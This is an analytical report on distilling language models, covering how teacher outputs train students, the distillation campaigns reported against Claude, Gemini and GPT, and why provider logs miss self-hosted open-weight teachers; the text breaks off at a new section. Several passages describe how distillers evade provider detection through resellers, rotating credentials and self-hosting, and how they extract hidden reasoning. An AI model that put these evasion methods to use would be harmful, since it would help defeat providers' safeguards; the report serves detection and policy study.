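# Distillation from self-hosted open-weight models and the limits of detection by API providers

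## Distillation, open weights and what an API provider can see

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Most distillation is routine. A company builds a large model that is expensive to run, then distils it into a smaller one that it can offer more cheaply. Research groups and start-ups also distil models, often with somebody else's model as the teacher.

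The word "distillation" has recently gained a worse reputation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using networks of fraudulent accounts to collect responses from its Claude models, and of training models on those responses. The requests came through Anthropic's API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. Anthropic could make the accusation because those requests left traces in its logs. Provider-side detection means finding distillation from the requests, accounts and network data that a provider logs.

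Some capable models are free to download. A developer that runs one on its own hardware can produce training data in bulk without sending requests to any model company. Outsiders learn of this only if the developer publishes how it trained its model or someone works it out by other means.

### One training example, from prompt to student

Suppose a developer wants its student model to get better at school mathematics. The developer chooses prompts, collects the teacher model's responses, pairs each prompt with its response, and fine-tunes the student on the pairs. This example is invented, but it follows the generic steps in the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies.

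The teacher model receives a prompt to count the whole numbers from 1 to 999 that are multiples of neither 2 nor 5. It responds in tokens, the short chunks of text that language models read and write, and it writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before giving the result. There are 499 multiples of 2 and 199 multiples of 5, but the 99 multiples of 10 are in both groups, so the count is 999 − 499 − 199 + 99 = 400. A student model that trains on this trace learns the method as well as the answer. A prompt and its response make up one exchange, the unit companies use to report the size of the campaigns they detect.

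Teacher models make mistakes, so the developer asks for four solutions to each problem and filters them. Here, three give the correct answer, 400. The fourth omits the step of adding the multiples of 10 back and gives 301, so a short script that compares each result with the known answer deletes it. Other filters remove near-duplicates or solutions that reach 400 by luck. Detecting the lucky ones usually requires another model or a human reviewer.

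The surviving pairs go into supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage of training in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The student takes in the prompt and the solution so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's solution, the training run adjusts the student's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so as to lower

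L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the student's probability for the token that the teacher actually wrote. If the student gives that token a probability of 0.1, it adds about 2.3 to the total; once training has pushed the probability up to 0.6, it adds about 0.5. One solution barely changes anything, so developers need a great many. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI puts the SFT dataset of the institute's Olmo 3 model at 20 billion tokens. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for a single exchange in the campaigns against Claude. At that length, 20 billion tokens would be somewhere between 800,000 and 2 million exchanges.

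The formula uses only the teacher's text, so an ordinary API is enough for SFT. The term "distillation" also has an older, narrower meaning that requires more than text. Lambert explains that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean used it in 2015 for training a student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution, so that the student also learns which other tokens the teacher nearly chose. Closed APIs don't expose that information, but anyone who has the teacher's weights can compute it. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher scores each token, depends on it.

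### What else a teacher is good for

Developers can use a teacher model to write answers for another model to train on, but this may not be the largest use of a teacher. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also describes developers using a teacher to invent tasks, clean data and grade answers. All of these uses produce capability-building data, meaning model-generated text, reasoning, task attempts or grades that a developer uses to make another model more capable.

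Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu had Claude write tasks, supply solutions and set up tests for them, score and filter training data, and judge the outputs of other models. Over ten days in June, most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu were for cleaning up text that Zhipu had already distilled. According to the same source, Xiaomi had Claude write both the developer's request and the model's reply in a conversation.

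Grading matters most in reinforcement learning, where the student attempts a task itself and the training run rewards the attempts that succeed. A script can grade the multiples problem above, but nobody has a script that can tell whether a large program still does everything it did before it was translated into another programming language. CNAS uses a case like this to show why a developer would want a very capable model as the judge. According to Anthropic's February account, DeepSeek used Claude in roughly this role, to grade answers against written rubrics.

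The teacher's contribution is much harder to see in these cases. In reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own text, and the teacher supplies only a score. When a teacher cleans data, it contributes partly by deleting lines. Lambert gives an example in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. A developer uses a GPT model to generate data, then trains a small model on that data to turn PDFs into clean text. The small model processes a huge number of documents, and the developer trains a new model from scratch on the output. Lambert leaves open whether the final model counts as distilled from GPT.

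Distillation can also be indirect, as when a developer distills an open-weight model whose makers trained it partly on a closed model's outputs. This developer never contacts the closed model's provider.

### Closed models, open weights and three ways to run them

A closed model is one whose maker keeps the weights private. Outsiders can use it only through the maker or a licensed host, as with Claude or OpenAI's main GPT models. The maker decides what to return with each answer and usually withholds the full reasoning trace. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, a change Anthropic made partly to make stolen transcripts less useful as training data.

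Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Open-weight models include Moonshot AI's Kimi models, many of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, and OpenAI's GPT-oss. Those that reason write out their traces in full, and whoever runs the model can save them. Developers use such models as teachers. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) describes training students for financial reasoning on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* describes a smaller project, in which the student had kept answering in Thai when asked for Lao. After distillation from Kimi, it reached 93% of the teacher's score at translating into Lao.

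A developer can run an open-weight model in three ways. It can buy machines and load the weights onto them. It can rent machines from a cloud company, which supplies the chips and electricity while the developer runs the model. Or it can send prompts to the API of a hosting company that runs the model, as it would with a closed model. Together AI rents out clusters of AI chips and also sells API access, so it can supply only the hardware to one customer and run the model for another.

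Only the first two cases count as self-hosted generation. In the third, the model is open but runs on another company's server, and that company can log everything a closed provider could. It may have less reason to examine those logs. CNAS points out that the big cloud companies profit from offering many models, whoever makes them, and that they host models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot alongside American ones. A host can also forbid customers to train on outputs even where the model's licence allows it, which is why the documentation of NanoGPT, a small reseller of model access, distinguishes the licence from the host's policy.

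The word "self-hosted" can mislead in this literature. CNAS applies it to routing software that a distiller runs on its own computer to spread requests across several providers. The models are still Claude or GPT running on someone else's servers, so this is ordinary API distillation made harder to detect.

The legal position differs as well. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation from a permissively licensed open model as authorised, as it does a company's distillation of its own models. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as covert, unauthorised and industrial in scale. Lambert argues that these campaigns should not be called "distillation attacks", because the offence is using fake accounts and tricking models into revealing hidden reasoning, while the training method is standard in the industry. The companies' investigators are looking for people who break their rules, and a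 developer does not break those rules by running a permissively licensed model at home.

### Four kinds of signal

CNAS sorts what a provider can observe into prompt, identity, network and behavioural signals. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, tells companies to watch for much the same things: anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviours. CNAS discusses APIs but not teachers that run locally, though its list can be used to work out which signals would remain in that case.

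Prompt signals are the content of the requests and of the model's responses. A single prompt rarely reveals much. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which is an ordinary office request. It becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. A developer who runs the teacher model locally can send it the same prompts in the same numbers, but they pass only between the developer's own programs and are logged only if the developer chooses to log them.

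An API provider also sees details that can identify a user: the account, email address, payment card and API key, a password-like code that shows whom to bill. Anthropic says that it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that the metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Downloaded weights can be run without an account or payment card. The site that hosts the files may keep a record of the download, but one download is enough for any number of prompts, and the files can be copied.

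Network signals are clues about where a request comes from, such as an IP address that doesn't match the account's country or traffic routed through an anonymising service. API providers can collect them because customers send requests from outside the provider's network. When a developer runs the teacher model in its own data centre, the traffic stays on the developer's internal network, so the company that released the model has no address to record.

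An API provider can see patterns of behaviour over time. Anthropic saw DeepSeek's accounts sending synchronised traffic with shared payment methods, and when it released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Self-hosted generation also produces patterns, since running chips for weeks to write training data uses power and costs money. The model's developer can't see that usage, though a cloud provider renting out the chips might.

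Distillers who use APIs already know how to fake much of what a provider can see. CNAS describes "transfer stations", businesses that resell access to American models through bought credentials and rotating addresses, and that mix the distiller's requests with ordinary customers' traffic. This can hide the distiller's identity, location and behaviour, but the company running the model still receives the prompts, because the model needs them to produce answers. If the distiller runs the teacher model locally, no API provider receives the prompts either.

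Self-hosting also takes away the provider's means of responding. A company that suspects distillation at its API can ban accounts, demand identity documents or alter what the model returns. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Those methods act on requests sent to Anthropic. The maker of an open-weight model cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. As API defences improve, a downloaded teacher should become more attractive to distillers.

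### Three questions

How much data generation could developers move from closed APIs to models they run themselves? What share of known distillation cases involved closed models? Can anyone use what API companies have detected to infer how much generation happens where they could not detect it?

International agreements on AI development may have to limit or check training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that states in control of their own data centres could blur the line between training a model and running one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking a developer's declared use of a model by re-running a random sample of the prompts, but this would not detect use that the developer never declared. A verifier therefore needs to know how much use could go undeclared and whether the API companies' logs would reveal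 it.

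## Which teacher models the detected cases involved

Nearly every public accusation of distillation concerns a closed model. Between January 2025 and the end of September 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several arms of the US government accused seven named Chinese developers. The only open-weight teacher in those accusations is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which appears on a list of models that Moonshot allegedly used. This pattern is to be expected, because most of the cases began with a company reading its own logs, which don't record queries to models that other people host themselves.

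### The accusations

The first prominent case followed DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025, when OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. According to Just Security, the suspicion began with Microsoft researchers who had observed API traffic in 2024, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence". OpenAI did not say how much output was involved. It repeated the accusation in a memo to US lawmakers on 12 February 2026. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited accounts associated with DeepSeek employees in the memo and also complained about other Chinese model companies and university labs.

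Google publicly reported distillation attacks on Gemini at about the same time. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes a single campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests. According to CNAS, the campaign targeted Gemini's reasoning traces, and Google has not said who ran it.

In its far more detailed disclosure of February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1 percent of the total. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so Anthropic could check the timing against MiniMax's public product roadmap. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

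The next campaign, involving Alibaba, was the largest reported. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, gives Anthropic's figures of 28.8 million exchanges, or about 640,000 a day, through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Anthropic's September threat report later also named Zhipu, which also trades as Z.AI, and Xiaomi.

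The US government made its own accusations in April. In a memo covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House blamed mostly China-based actors. TechRadar reported that the State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable. Anthropic had already named the same three companies in February, so the table below leaves out both documents.

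Moonshot faced a new accusation in July, just after it released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. According to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. The next day, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model.

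Bessent's remark is unusual because it points to evidence in the student model rather than in a provider's logs. It's also hard to interpret, because a student can pick up traces of Claude through indirect distillation, or from Claude's writing on the public web, without the student's developer sending Anthropic any requests.

OpenAI took longer, about two months, to name anyone publicly, even though it had the logs. *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, said in the same week that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled from OpenAI. OpenAI accused Moonshot on 30 September. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) reports that OpenAI logged 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts aimed at its models' hidden reasoning, and that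 it had been disrupting the campaign since July.

The NSA, CISA and FBI issued their joint advisory between those two dates. It names six developers and, for most of them, the specific models they allegedly used.

| Date | Accuser | Accused | Teacher models | Reported volume | How it came to light | Open or closed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | OpenAI models | No total | API traffic that Microsoft researchers observed | Closed |
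| 12 February 2026 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | OpenAI models | No total | Accounts associated with DeepSeek employees | Closed |
| February 2026 | Google | Nobody named | Gemini | Over 100,000 prompts | Requests to Gemini | Closed |
| 23 February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Claude | Over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts | Anthropic's logs, with some help from other companies | Closed |
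| June 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | Claude | 28.8 million exchanges, almost 25,000 accounts | Accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba | Closed |
| 22 July 2026 | White House | Moonshot | Claude Fable | No total | Officials' statements | Closed |
| 8 September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, plus gpt-oss-20b | "Billions of tokens" in "millions of exchanges" | Government advisory, with no source for each model | Closed, except one entry |
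| September 2026 | Anthropic | Zhipu (Z.AI), Xiaomi | Claude | Not in the exchange total below | Anthropic's threat intelligence team | Closed |
| 30 September 2026 | OpenAI | Moonshot | OpenAI's reasoning models | 16,000 requests, 4,000 accounts | OpenAI's logs | Closed |

The accused companies have mostly stayed silent. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and Moonshot did not reply to CyberScoop in July. None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). SCSP records a denial from Alibaba, but of a separate allegation about the supply of AI chips.

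The Next Web reports that Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected it on 9 September as lacking factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

Outsiders can't check most of these claims. SCSP labels the exchange counts as provider-reported allegations that nobody has independently verified, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. But the doubt is mainly about who sent the requests and what they did with the responses. A count of open and closed teachers depends on which model was used, and Anthropic is unlikely to be wrong that an account was using Claude, even though it could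 be wrong about which company was behind the account.

### Counting the teachers

All nine accusations in the table involve closed teachers, and one of them, the advisory, also involves an open-weight teacher.

However, the rows overlap heavily, and DeepSeek and Moonshot each appear in four. Counting each developer once leaves seven named companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun, Zhipu and Xiaomi. All seven allegedly used closed teachers, and Moonshot allegedly also used an open-weight one.

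Teacher models can be counted by name only in the advisory, because the other accusations mostly name whole families such as Claude or Gemini. The agencies name specific models for DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists Z.AI's two teachers as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Accused developer | Teachers named in the advisory | Open-weight teachers |
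|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 12 | 0 |
| Moonshot | 18 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 0 |
| MiniMax | 6 | 0 |
| StepFun | 9 | 0 |
| Z.AI | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 1 |

Closed models make up 50 of the 51 entries (98 percent), including 29 of the 30 in the two bulleted lists (97 percent).

Some of these 30 entries are repeats. Moonshot's list includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which is Google's nickname for the same model. It also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice, once with thinking mode on. Eight more models appear on both DeepSeek's and Moonshot's lists, if Google's preview versions are treated as the same models as the finished versions. Removing these ten repeats leaves 20 distinct models, 19 of which are closed.

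The entries for the other four companies are less specific, and five can't be matched to a single model: "Claude-4", "Claude Sonnet", "Claude Opus" (twice) and Claude Code, which is a coding tool that runs on Claude models. Excluding those five and merging the remaining repeats leaves 30 distinct models in the whole advisory. Twenty-nine of them are closed, again 97 percent.

The dates are a bigger problem than the duplicates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled its twelve teachers between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates the release of V3 to December 2024 and R1 to January 2025. Most of the twelve teachers had not been released by then. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May, and Grok 4 came out in July. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (August) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) came out even after the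 advisory's own mid-2025 cut-off. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time. The advisory also lists "GPT-4 Mini", a name OpenAI never used, which may have been available too if the agencies meant GPT-4o mini.

DeepSeek kept updating both models during 2025, and the agencies may have used "R1" and "V3" for all the later versions too. That would explain most of the teachers, but not the cut-off.

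Other lists have the same problem as DeepSeek's. MiniMax supposedly used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. Moonshot's list includes GPT-3, although OpenAI had retired the original GPT-3 models well before mid-2025, the earliest date the agencies give for Moonshot's campaign. The lists look more like pools of model names that someone linked to each company than records of which data went into which student, so percentages calculated from them are rough at best. Still, removing the doubtful entries would not add any open-weight models to the lists.

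The count by exchange covers only those campaigns for which a company published a number. Anthropic's four figures add up as follows:

0.15 million (DeepSeek) + 3.4 million (Moonshot) + 13 million (MiniMax) + 28.8 million (Alibaba) = 45.35 million

SCSP's headline figure is slightly lower, at 44.8 million, apparently because it adds Anthropic's rounded February total of 16 million to the 28.8 million. Google's 100,000 prompts and OpenAI's 16,000 requests bring the higher total to about 45.5 million, all sent to closed models.

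The total number of exchanges is the least useful of the three results, though it looks the most impressive. Anthropic reported 99.7 percent of them, so the total mostly reflects which company publishes its figures. The figures also aren't comparable, because OpenAI's covers attempts to extract hidden reasoning while Anthropic's covers whole campaigns. The open-weight share of all alleged exchanges can't be computed from the public record, because the one open-weight entry has no reported volume. The agencies report billions of tokens across all six companies without dividing them by model, so Moonshot could have taken a few thousand responses from gpt-oss-20b or a few million.

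### The gpt-oss-20b entry

Gpt-oss-20b is the smaller of the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025. It can run on a good laptop, and its licence lets anyone use and modify it, including to train other models. Its inclusion is therefore strange in an advisory about companies extracting restricted capabilities from the best American models.

The advisory lists the model in a bullet point between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-3. The agencies don't explain beside the entry how they learned that Moonshot had used it, or what for. They introduce the list by saying only that Moonshot used "the following models" to distil skills such as software engineering and maths. They never say that Moonshot did anything wrong with this model in particular.

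Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, a month before gpt-oss came out, so gpt-oss can't have contributed to the original K2. It could have contributed to later versions or to K3.

The agencies could have found out in several ways. Moonshot may have sent its requests to a hosting company that runs gpt-oss, in which case the host's logs would show them. This fits the rest of the advisory, which describes requests sent through cloud companies and other intermediaries. The agencies might instead have obtained intelligence from inside Moonshot, such as code or configuration files that listed the models in use. Or somebody may have copied a list of models that Moonshot had been testing, which included gpt-oss-20b. This last possibility is more plausible because GPT-3 appears in the next line.

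The entry is a single bullet point with no details, so it doesn't establish which explanation is correct. If the evidence came from a host's logs, this is another case of detection on a server Moonshot didn't control, except that the model was open-weight. If Moonshot was running gpt-oss-20b on its own machines, this would be the only publicly known case in which outsiders detected self-hosted generation.

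### Why the share was bound to be high

A case enters this record only if a developer sends requests, directly or through a reseller, to a model on someone else's server, and those requests break the rules of the company that runs it. The company must also notice the requests, work out who was responsible, and decide to say so publicly.

A developer that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware drops out at the first step, and would also drop out at the third if the licence permits distillation. The record would therefore contain almost only closed teachers, even if most distillation used open ones.

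The share of closed models among detected teachers can be a poor guide to their share among all teachers. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that developers run 1,000 distillation projects, 800 with open-weight teachers on their own machines and 200 with closed teachers through an API. If half of the API projects are detected, but only one in 200 of the self-hosted ones, the detected cases will include 100 closed teachers and 4 open ones, so 96 percent will be closed. If 800 projects used closed teachers and 200 used open ones, the same detection rates would produce 400 closed cases and 1 open one, or 99.8 percent closed. The true share of closed teachers would be 80 percent instead of 20, but their share of detected cases would be less than four percentage points higher.

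In general, let q be the true share of projects with closed teachers, a the chance that such a project becomes public, and b the same chance for a project with a self-hosted open-weight teacher. Then

recorded share of closed teachers = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

When b is zero, the recorded share is 100 percent for any q above zero. When b is tiny compared with a, the share stays close to 100 percent unless almost nobody uses closed teachers. Calculating q from the recorded share requires knowing a and b, and no one has measured either.

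CNAS notes that the published figures cover only campaigns that companies detected and disclosed, and concludes that the real volume is probably far larger. This is a reasonable inference about distillation from closed American models, which is CNAS's subject. It doesn't extend to open-weight teachers, because the disclosures include no figure for them.

The accusers also had little reason to look for open-weight teachers. The advisory is about campaigns against American companies, so it would have left out a Chinese open-weight teacher such as Qwen, however heavily a developer relied on it. The Trump administration deliberately distinguishes between using open-weight models and copying closed ones. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the administration as backing open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of copying a closed one.

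The detected cases also exclude indirect distillation. CNAS points out that Chinese developers can freely distil from one another's models once one of them has trained on the outputs of American models, and none of that activity appears in Anthropic's logs.

### The closed cases that are missing too

The record also leaves out plenty of distillation from closed models, some of which happens on servers that the model's maker can't see. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the requests go to Amazon. According to CNAS, Amazon promises not to share inputs or outputs with the models' makers, so Anthropic may never learn about a distillation campaign run this way.

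Other cases are missing because nobody chose to make an accusation. The best-known example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. During the 2026 trial between Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. In the exchange that Interconnects quotes, Musk replied that AI companies generally distil one another, then answered "Partly" when asked whether that meant yes.

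Musk's testimony is better evidence than most of the table because he heads the company that did the distilling. The teacher was also closed, so if xAI were added to the seven named developers, all eight cases would involve closed teachers. But the admission came under questioning in court, and Musk did not say how much xAI had distilled or from which particular model.

In the same Interconnects article, Lambert judges that, like xAI, most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources have very likely distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. The providers' terms generally forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, but Lambert says providers have largely not enforced this. Before the recent Chinese cases, Lambert knew of only one prominent instance of a provider restricting a company's accounts over it.

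All seven named developers are Chinese, partly because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese developer therefore breaks Anthropic's rules simply by getting access. An American start-up with an ordinary paid account breaks them only when it trains a competing model, which Anthropic can't see. The detected cases are therefore a poor guide to which companies distil and, for much the same reason, to which models they use as teachers.

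Distillation from open-weight models draws no accusation, even when the developer discloses it. Lambert describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and the Allen Institute's Olmo models as distilled from a mix of open and closed ones. Neither appears in any list of cases, because neither broke anyone's rules. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) also finds that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models. Information about these projects comes from the developers themselves, and their published training recipes are a better place to look for open-weight teachers than any provider's logs.

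## What published training recipes say about open-weight teachers

Lambert notes in Interconnects that Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models are among the few models with public post-training datasets. Post-training is everything that comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge general collection. Most teachers are used during post-training, which includes SFT and reinforcement learning.

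The outside teachers for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, were open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese. *Nemotron 3 Ultra MOPD*, an outside reader's notes on Nvidia's technical report, lists versions of DeepSeek, GLM (Zhipu's model family), Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax, plus OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. These models generated SFT examples and some of the data for Nvidia's own specialised teachers. The list includes no Claude, Gemini or closed GPT models.

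All five Chinese developers on the list are among the six that the American agencies accused in September of distilling closed models. If the agencies are right, Nemotron 3 Ultra may have been indirectly distilled from Claude or GPT.

Nvidia used similar teachers in 2025. Its Llama-Nemotron post-training dataset has about 30 million examples, written mostly by Qwen and DeepSeek models. That is slightly more than the number of exchanges in Alibaba's alleged campaign against Claude. Nvidia produced its dataset without fake accounts, though Claude's answers were presumably more useful for training than Nvidia's examples, some of which came from models with only 7 billion parameters.

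### Synthetic data that other developers download

Teachers also generate pretraining data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes several such synthetic datasets, including a legal one. When Nvidia added it to the pretraining data of a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano, average accuracy on a stand-in for the legal reasoning test LegalBench rose from 64.6 to 74.7.

Once Nvidia publishes such data, other developers can use it without running the teacher. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the Nvidia data one group used. Five sets of synthetic code contain about 413 billion tokens, and Nvidia's "specialised" and SFT-style sets, which are also largely synthetic, contain another 607 billion. The developers repeated each set between two and six times, so roughly 1.02 trillion distinct tokens became 3.7 trillion training tokens, or about 16 percent of the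 total.

The distinct tokens alone amount to about fifty times Olmo 3's SFT dataset. Pretraining text is usually cheaper and less carefully filtered than SFT examples, so the two token counts are not directly comparable. But a count of developers who run a teacher model would miss this group's use of Nvidia's data.

### The recipes side by side

Smaller developers rely on many of the same teachers. Prime Intellect, a start-up that pools contributors' computers, used DeepSeek-R1 to produce the two million reasoning traces of SYNTHETIC-1 in early 2025. A few months later, it used a newer version of R1 and other open-weight models to produce four million more for SYNTHETIC-2. Together, the two sets contain more traces than the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek and Moonshot combined.

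The Allen Institute then reused over 100,000 of the SYNTHETIC-2 examples in Olmo 3, along with data from Nvidia and from OpenThoughts, another open dataset project. After SFT, Olmo 3 went through preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two responses to the same prompt. The institute took the better response from Qwen3-32B and the worse one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

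Nvidia has also used an outside model as a point of comparison in training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how the company trained a model to teach good chat behaviour to its other models. For each prompt, a judge compared this chat teacher's response with a fixed response from Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B. The chat teacher received a reward for doing well against Gemma and did not have to imitate Gemma's text. Whether Gemma counts as a "teacher" here depends on the definition, but it did supply capability-building data.

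| Recipe | Teacher | What the teacher supplied | Stage | Type of teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron data (2025) | Mostly Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1 | About 30 million examples | SFT and reinforcement learning | Open-weight |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, gpt-oss-120b | SFT examples, data for specialised teachers, judging | Post-training | Open-weight |
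| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | More than ten specialised Nvidia models | A score for each token the student wrote | On-policy distillation | Own models |
| Nemotron 3.5 (October 2026) | Gemma 4 31B | One fixed response per prompt for comparison | Preference training of the chat teacher | Open-weight |
| German-English model (July 2026) | The models behind Nvidia's synthetic datasets | About 1.02 trillion distinct tokens | Pretraining | Indirect |
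| SYNTHETIC-1 (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 | 2 million reasoning traces | SFT | Open-weight |
| SYNTHETIC-2 (2025) | A newer DeepSeek-R1 and other open models | 4 million reasoning traces | SFT | Open-weight |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | A mix of open and closed models | About 20 billion tokens | SFT | Mixed |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B | Pairs of better and worse responses | Preference training | Open-weight |
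| DeepSeek-R1's distilled models (2025) | DeepSeek-R1, with some data from DeepSeek-V3 | About 800,000 examples | SFT | Own models |
| Smaller Qwen3 models (2025) | The two largest Qwen3 models | Responses, then token probabilities | SFT, then on-policy distillation | Own models |
| Inkling (July 2026) | Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models | Synthetic examples, a small fraction of compute | First round of SFT | Open-weight |
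| MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) | Microsoft's own models | Self-distillation | Reinforcement learning | Own models |

The table covers only developers that chose to publish, so it can't show what most developers do. It also doesn't show where each teacher ran. A developer that names Kimi K2.5 in its recipe may have run the model itself or used a hosting company's API. Prime Intellect's datasets are clearer on this point because the project's purpose was to spread the work over contributors' hardware.

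### Developers' own models as teachers

DeepSeek's R1 paper shows that a developer can train capable small models using its own model as the teacher. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning problems, and used them to train six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families with supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. Alibaba used its two largest Qwen3 models to teach the smaller ones, first by training them on the teachers' written responses and then through on-policy distillation. It reported that on-policy distillation took about a tenth of the computing time that reinforcement learning would have needed.

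Nvidia uses the same technique to merge several models into one. According to Nvidia, it trained more than ten specialists for Nemotron 3 Ultra and then distilled them all into a single student. The specialists covered areas such as software engineering, search and safety. The student writes a response, y₁, y₂ and so on, and for each token the training run compares the probability that the student gave it (p_S) with the probability that the relevant specialist would have given it (p_T). Over many responses, it tries to lower the average of

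D = Σₜ [log p_S(yₜ) − log p_T(yₜ)]

with both probabilities depending on the prompt and the tokens so far. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the specialist would have given it 0.05. The token adds about 2.5 to the sum, so the student learns to write it less often. If the specialist would have given it 0.9, the token contributes about −0.4, and the student learns to write it more often.

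This comparison is much simpler if both models split text into the same tokens, as models built from one base normally do. That is probably why Nvidia used outside models to write text for SFT and in-house models for token-by-token scoring.

Some developers say they avoid outside reasoning data altogether. Microsoft AI (2026) states that its MAI-Thinking-1 model began reinforcement learning "with no prior exposure to reasoning traces". The company trained three specialist models, one for science and maths, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety, and used self-distillation to keep the training going over thousands of steps. If Microsoft's account is accurate, a well-funded developer can do without an outside teacher model at this stage. Most developers have less money, and a good set of traces lets them skip some of the expensive early training.

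An agreement limiting distillation from other companies' models would not apply to any of this work, but one limiting capability gains from synthetic data would have to cover it.

### Inkling and Avocado

Outsiders learned that two commercial models had open-weight teachers, even though nobody had any logs. One developer disclosed this itself, and someone told reporters about the other model.

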